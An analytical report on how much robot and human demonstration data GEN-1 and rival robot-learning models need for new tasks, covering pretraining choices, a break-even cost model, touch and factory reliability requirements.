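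EgoScale's figure of a single robot demonstration leaves out even more of the training than Generalist's figure of one hour. The team also gave the model 100 human demonstrations of the shirt task and 100 for each of the three bottles. Before that, the model went through an extra phase, called mid-training, on 344 other tabletop tasks. People and a robot performed these tasks in matching scenes with matching cameras, which produced about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. The robot failed at both new tasks if the researchers left out either mid-training or the original human pretraining. With new tools, Generalist's model likewise needed hours of human task data before minutes of robot data.

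The published results fit GEN-1's hour of robot data better than its 99% success rate. Open-HumanWAM averaged 87.5% success in its robot trials with 50 demonstrations per task, or 50 minutes of robot data if each lasted a minute. Dyna used up to 10 hours per task and reached an average score of 53%, though its tasks may have been harder. All these groups relied mainly on imitation, without the reinforcement learning and human guidance used for GEN-1, which may account for much of the gap between their results and its 99%.

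### Whether pretraining should include robots

Kareer and colleagues present the main evidence against leaving robot data out of pretraining. They took versions of a vision-language-action model (VLA) pretrained on increasingly varied robot data, then fine-tuned each one with and without recordings of people. The human recordings showed something missing from the robot data, such as a different home or the rule for sorting eggs by colour.

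The human data did not help when the model had no robot pretraining, or when it was pretrained on a quarter of the full variety of robot data. It did help at three quarters or more, and it helped most when pretraining also included other types of robot. Adding human data raised the full model's success at tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen from 32% to 71%, and its egg-sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%. The model's internal representations of human and robot recordings formed separate groups when it had little robot pretraining, and increasingly overlapped as it had more. Kareer and colleagues conclude that varied robot experience teaches a model to recognise the same action in different bodies.

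This seems to contradict Generalist's approach, but the experiment used only 14 hours of human recordings and added them after pretraining. A model may need varied robot experience to learn from a few hours of human video, but not to learn from tens of thousands of hours. EgoScale and Dyna-2 both improved with human-only pretraining. GEN-1's matched grippers may also leave a smaller gap between human and robot data.

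In *HumanScale*, Ma's group pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of human data and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same robot demonstrations. Prediction error was similar on familiar tasks (0.0067 with human pretraining and 0.0071 with robot pretraining). On new tasks, the error was about 20% lower with human pretraining (0.0204, compared with 0.0254).

The paper's abstract makes the advantage sound larger. It reports success rates 52.5 and 90 points higher for human pretraining, in a passage about equal amounts of human and robot data. Those gains come from the three-task trials described above, which compared the human-pretrained model with one that had no human or robot pretraining and did not include the robot-pretrained model.

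*Open-HumanWAM* compared pretraining on human data with pretraining on robot data in simulation. With 100 hours of pretraining, robot data did slightly better in altered scenes. From 500 hours upwards, human data did better in every setting, and 1,000 hours of human data did better than 5,000 hours of robot data. At 5,000 hours, the success rate with new backgrounds was 52.3% after human pretraining and 45.6% after robot pretraining.

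People work faster and pause less than robots, so 100 hours of human data in HumanScale contained about 45,000 trajectories, compared with 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. This favours human data in an hour-for-hour comparison, but the advantage is real for a developer who pays by the hour. The robot recordings also came from a narrower range of places, so the difference in results may be due as much to the variety of places as to whether a human or a robot did the task. The same group ran both studies, and an independent repeat would strengthen the result.

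Developers can also combine the two sources. Ma's group pretrained a larger model on 14,618 hours of robot data, then made versions that added human video. It tested them on 20 real tasks with no demonstrations, giving the robot a picture of the desired result. Average success rose from 20.0% with robot data alone to 26.0% with 15,901 hours of human video and 30.5% with 45,938 hours. Each rate is based on 200 attempts, so the 10.5-point gain could plausibly be from 2 to 19 points.

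The proportion of robot data also mattered. When robot data made up half of every training batch, success on the hard tasks rose from 19% to 27%, mainly because two-handed work and stacking improved. But success on the easy tasks fell from 42% to 31%, so the overall average slipped to 29.0%.

The case for including robot data in pretraining is strongest when a model must do a task without being trained on it. The group says its models pretrained only on human data can't run a robot directly, because they weren't trained to control one. In zero-shot simulation tests, increasing the robot data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised success from 2.8% to 11.5%, and adding 45,938 hours of human data raised it only to 13.9%. A developer who will fine-tune the model anyway, as Generalist does with GEN-1, can add robot data at that stage. To reach its longer-term goal of zero-shot performance, Generalist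 may need either robot data in pretraining or grippers for people and robots so similar that the difference between person and robot hardly matters.

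## What one-hour adaptation implies for the cost and scaling of robot learning

An hour of robot data costs little compared with the half-million hours of human recordings used to pretrain GEN-1, so the value of the approach depends on how many tasks share that pretraining. In Generalist's essay on world models and VLAs, chief executive Pete Florence explains why the company aims to reduce the robot data a task needs while raising performance.

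Florence prefers goal-driven research, which picks an outcome and solves whatever stands in the way, to idea-driven research, which improves on the latest method. X suits goal-driven research because developers can measure X for any kind of model. He expects "broad commercial viability" at the company's intermediate milestone of 99% success with about an hour of robot data. But X covers only one of the costs of a new task.

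### How many tasks pay for the pretraining

The total cost of preparing a robot for N tasks is:

C = P + N·a

P is the cost of pretraining, which all the tasks share, and a is the cost of adapting the model to each one. A developer who trains every task from scratch avoids P but has a higher cost per task. If that cost is a₀ without pretraining and a₁ with it, the two approaches cost the same when:

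N = P / (a₀ − a₁)

As an invented example, suppose pretraining on 500,000 hours of human recordings cuts the robot data needed for each task from 100 hours to 1, saving 99 hours per task. If an hour of human recording costs as much as an hour on a robot, the developer recovers the cost of the pretraining data after about 5,050 tasks (500,000 / 99). If it costs a fifth as much, the pretraining data costs the equivalent of 100,000 robot hours, and the developer recovers that after about 1,010 tasks.

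Generalist has not published its cost per hour, so the one-fifth figure is a guess. Andrew Barry, its chief technology officer, told Automated that handheld devices capture data "very inexpensively" compared with many other techniques. The example also leaves out computing costs and salaries. If including them doubled P, the developer would need twice as many tasks.

N is the number of tasks, not robots. A company that uses 1,000 robots to fold the same box collects the data only once, so even 100 hours of data comes to six minutes per robot. One-hour adaptation is worth more to a small factory that needs a single robot and changes its products every month.

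The example also compares GEN-1 with training from scratch, but developers can now start from other pretrained models. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes fine-tuning one such model on less than nine hours of data for most tasks. Compared with a model that needs nine hours, GEN-1 would save eight hours per task, so recovering its pretraining cost would take 12,500 tasks, even with cheap human recordings. This comparison is rough, because the other model also had a pretraining cost and its success rates were much lower.

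### Adding the rest of the work

The cost per task should include human task data, practice on the robot, testing and installation. The table below adds these to the example, with a human hour still costing a fifth as much as a robot hour. The 80 hours of human task data is the most Generalist reported for any one of GEN-1's new tools, and the other added figures are invented.

| Work added to each task | Cost without pretraining, in robot hours | Cost with pretraining, in robot hours | Tasks needed to recover the outlay |
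|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 1,010 |
| 20 hours of human task data | 100 | 5 | 1,053 |
| 80 hours of human task data | 100 | 17 | 1,205 |
| 80 hours of human task data and 40 hours of robot practice | 100 | 57 | 2,326 |
| The same, plus 60 hours of testing and installation for both approaches | 160 | 117 | 2,326 |

Cheap human task data changes the break-even point only slightly. But if a human hour cost as much as a robot hour, using 80 human hours per task would reduce the saving to 19 hours, and the developer would need about 26,300 tasks to break even. Robot practice has a larger effect than cheap human data because robot hours are expensive. The table assumes that only the pretrained model practises. If both models needed the same practice, it would not affect the break-even point.

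Testing and installation don't affect the break-even point either, because both approaches need them. They do reduce the benefit to the customer. Pretraining cuts the cost of a task by 99% in the first row but by only 27% in the last.

Generalist AI writes that beyond some threshold of pretraining, "the cost of adaptation becomes negligible". That may become true of data and computing for simple tasks. But in the last row of the table, cutting the robot data from an hour to five minutes would lower the cost of a task by less than 1%, and shortening installation by a day would save the customer far more.

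Once a task needs only an hour of robot data, more pretraining is also hard to justify by the data it saves. If Generalist doubled its corpus at a cost equivalent to another 100,000 robot hours, and this halved the data needed per task, it would have to adapt the model to 200,000 tasks to recover the money.

The stronger reason to continue is that a better model may do tasks that earlier models could not. Generalist AI expects each new generation to master more complex tasks. The cost model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that both approaches eventually reach the same performance. Generalist's unpretrained model succeeded at servicing a robot vacuum only 2% of the time, and as much task data as a developer could afford might not have been enough to fix that.

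### Whether data is still the main limit

Florence calls the idea that robotics lacks data "not a long-term view" and argues that researchers should plan for how their constraints will change. Barry says performance on a fixed set of tasks has improved whenever the company added data, even when that data was unrelated to the tasks and came from another country, and he sees no sign of this stopping.

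Barry's observation suggests that data still limits performance, since more of it keeps helping. This fits Generalist AI's statement in June 2026 that part of its new funding would go toward expanding data collection. Florence's claim is more convincing as a reason for Generalist to train its models from scratch.

Other limits, such as judgment, may now matter as much. According to the summary of another Automated episode, with Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, basic motor skills are improving fast and judgment has become the harder problem.

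Generalist AI compares GEN-0 to OpenAI's GPT-2, which showed that one language model could learn many tasks but was of little commercial use. It compares GEN-1 to GPT-3, which was good enough for a few jobs, such as writing advertising copy. Barry extends the comparison to GPT-4, which could do many more jobs but still could not replace a lawyer.

The comparison with GPT-3 reasonably describes how a general model becomes useful, starting with a few narrow jobs, but it is weaker evidence that scale caused GEN-1's improvement. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, whereas GEN-1's corpus was less than twice the size of GEN-0's. Generalist also changed the post-training.

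Generalist also has to arrange for people to make its recordings, whereas OpenAI could gather most of its text from the web. A factory needs a robot to test GEN-1 on a new job, and a failed attempt can damage a product, while a copywriter could test GPT-3 by typing a request and discard a bad slogan without harm. GEN-1.5's prompting is closer to the way people used GPT-3, but Generalist has shown it only on short, simple tasks. The company has not yet shown the wider range of mastered tasks expected of the next generation if the comparison with GPT-3 holds.

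### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but doubts it will happen soon. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken almost a year to collect, so matching the vision-language model at that rate would take about 100,000 years.

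GEN-1's corpus of half a million hours is equivalent to about 57 years of continuous recording. Before GEN-1's release, the corpus was growing by about 64 years of recordings per calendar year. At that rate, it would reach 100,000 years of recordings in about 1,560 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

The target is uncertain because time is a poor unit for comparing text with movement. A person might read 15,000 words in an hour, while a policy running at 100 steps a second produces 360,000 movements, most of them nearly identical to the one before. A vision-language model's training data also covers history, law and much else that is irrelevant to packing phones.

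Goldberg's argument doesn't depend on the exact number, however. A general-purpose robot needs data on a huge variety of objects and contacts, and he finds serious problems with the obvious cheap sources. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot reliably recover precise three-dimensional movements from it. Simulators work well for robots that walk or fly, but not for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

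Goldberg does not discuss handheld grippers, which avoid part of the problem with video by recording movement more directly. However, UMI's tracking was still off by several millimetres.

GEN-1 also has to do less than the robot Goldberg describes. It needs only enough general experience to learn a chosen task from a little more data, while Goldberg's robot would have to do every task immediately. GEN-1's results therefore suggest that useful robots can be built long before the data gap closes, but they don't suggest that 57 years of recordings are nearly enough for a general-purpose robot.

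### Whether dexterity needs touch

More hours of recording won't help if the recordings leave out something essential. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that touch is missing. He directs the argument mainly at developers who train humanoids on video of people.

Brooks begins with the successes of machine learning in speech, images and language, where engineers prepared the data in ways that preserved what people need to understand it. Speech software, for example, divides sound into frequency bands, using techniques that came partly from telephone engineering. People had already spent decades or centuries learning to record sound, pictures and words and reproduce them elsewhere, but nobody has comparable technology for touch.

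Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in the human hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In one experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

This applies to GEN-1 even though it uses simple grippers instead of humanoid hands, because Generalist's devices may not record the forces that people feel. If they don't, the recordings show how a person reacted when a phone caught on its case, but not the force they felt. The model would have to infer that force from visual cues, such as a slight tilt of the phone.

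The woman in the match experiment did eventually light the match, which also suggests that touch is not always essential. But she had a lifetime of experience with touch and could still feel forces elsewhere in her hand and arm. The result fits the view that a robot without touch can do some delicate tasks, but more slowly and less reliably.

Physical Intelligence tested its policies on some of the tasks that Brooks uses to illustrate the difficulty. The tasks come from a set of challenges by Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, which includes using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and cleaning a greasy pan. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported completing the hardest task in three of Holson's five categories and the second-hardest in the other two. The policies succeeded 52% of the time on average. A version that started from a vision-language model, without robot pretraining,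 completed none of the tasks.

The company does not mention touch sensors, and most of the tasks took less than nine hours of data. The results show that robots can learn such skills at least sometimes, and much sooner than Brooks's essay might lead a reader to expect. They are also consistent with his argument, because a robot that fails half the time may be missing information that touch would provide.

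The robot maker Figure has also reported gains from training on human video. It said its humanoids completed 56% of household trials, including folding towels and making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without its dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Holson, quoted by Brooks, argues that folding towels needs little force and only 1 to 3 centimetres of precision, so success with towels does not answer the objection. Among GEN-1's tasks, fitting a phone into a case is a better test than folding T-shirts.

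### From 99% to what a factory needs

As Barry says, "99% is not 99.99%". The difference grows when several robots work on the same product. If 20 robots each do one step with a 99% success rate, only 82% of products get through without a failure. At 99.99%, the figure is 99.8%.

Establishing a higher success rate also takes much more testing. The same calculation that gives a lower bound for GEN-1's long runs shows how many successes in a row a developer needs to support each rate with 95% confidence:

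| Success rate | Successes in a row | Robot time at 12.1 seconds a box |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 1 hour |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 10 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 101 hours |

A developer could record an hour of data and then need about 100 hours of flawless operation to show that the robot meets a 99.99% standard. Some of this testing can happen during paid work, with a person watching. After a failure, the developer would have to either extend the run or correct the model and start a new test.

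The success rate a customer needs depends on the cost of a failure, so not every factory needs 99.99%. Suppose a robot saves 10 cents on each box it folds. If clearing up after a failure costs $5, the robot saves money if it succeeds more than about 98% of the time. If each failure stops a production line and costs $50, the threshold rises to about 99.8%.

Amazon already uses robots that succeed well under 99% of the time. Its Vulcan robot, which takes products from crowded shelves, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) in early 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). About 19.4% of requests went to people because the robot could not plan a way to reach the item, and each handover can mean an extra trip for the whole shelf. Amazon still plans to use Vulcan more widely in 2027, which suggests that a robot can be useful at 90% if people can take over at low cost.

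### Other ways to reduce the data for a new task

Physical Intelligence is the clearest alternative to Generalist. It builds its VLAs on a Google vision-language model, as This Week in Robotic Learning explains, and trains them on data that includes teleoperated robots. Its *π0.7* (2026) introduced a model that also learns from human video and from robots' own attempts, including poor ones. To keep the model from copying the poor attempts, the developers label recordings by speed and quality, and can request fast, high-quality work when the robot runs.

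Without further fine-tuning, π0.7 matched the company's specialised models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The tasks still needed data, but the developers had already included the specialised models' practice on them in π0.7's training. This moved the cost from adaptation (a) to pretraining (P).

Its results on new combinations are closer to Florence's long-term goal of zero-shot performance. The model folded laundry on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data, and it succeeded as often as expert operators trying the job on those arms for the first time. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it did only part of the job, but did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions. The developers then used that coaching to train the model to generate the steps itself, without more teleoperation.

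For very precise work, the company combines a pretrained VLA with practice on the robot. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues compress the model's internal features into a small summary, then use reinforcement learning to train a much smaller network on it. They report that this takes minutes to a few hours of robot experience for tasks such as installing screws and inserting network plugs. This time covers only the practice, just as Generalist's hour covers only robot data.

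Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service, in testing since October, that lets outside developers upload data, fine-tune one of the company's models and run it over the internet. Developers usually collect demonstrations, train and test the model, and use its failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one customer, Almond, had a model that smooths the rough edges of small metal parts. The announcement does not say how many hours of data Almond recorded, but four days of repeated work is probably a better guide to a customer's effort than either company's data figures.

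Simulation could reduce the physical data needed for a task to zero. A developer would instead pay for computing and for engineers to model the objects, friction and contacts accurately. Goldberg considers such accurate modeling an unsolved problem for handling objects. GEN-1.5 has followed a few demonstrations from a simulator, but no success rates have been published.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do useful work. A company first uses conventional engineering to make a robot reliable enough for one job, then uses the robot's recordings to improve the learned parts of the system, and gradually moves to related jobs. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data (about 193,000 hours) in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is more than a third the size of GEN-1's corpus, and customers paid for the work that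 produced it. The recordings are much less varied than GEN-1's, though, because they come from a narrow range of jobs.

Generalist also wants data from deployed robots, and said in June that this cycle was beginning. Barry describes two obstacles. Many warehouses have poor internet connections, and customers have little reason to help train a supplier's robot. He thinks customers will cooperate if each contribution visibly improves their own system.

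Another possibility is to use general-purpose language models. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm after five attempts. Its success rates in larger robot tests are still low, but the economics are attractive because other uses of the model have already paid for most of its pretraining.

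| Approach | Reported need for a new task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | About one hour of robot data, plus undisclosed practice and any human task data | 99% on three tasks |
| Physical Intelligence, fine-tuning | Less than nine hours for most tasks | 52% on average on Holson's tasks |
| Physical Intelligence, π0.7 | No new robot data in some cases; spoken coaching in others | Laundry on an unfamiliar robot; air fryer with coaching |
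| Xu and colleagues | Minutes to a few hours of practice, after other training | Precise tasks such as inserting plugs |
| Simulation | No physical data in principle | No comparable success rate |
| Deployed robots (Ambi) | 22 years of data over four years of work | A few dropped packages an hour |

Readers cannot rank the approaches from the table, because using a key is harder than packing blocks and each developer counts different costs. Developers can also combine approaches. Florence argues that most choices between methods eventually become questions of how much of each to use. For example, Barry says Generalist can add web video to its own recordings.
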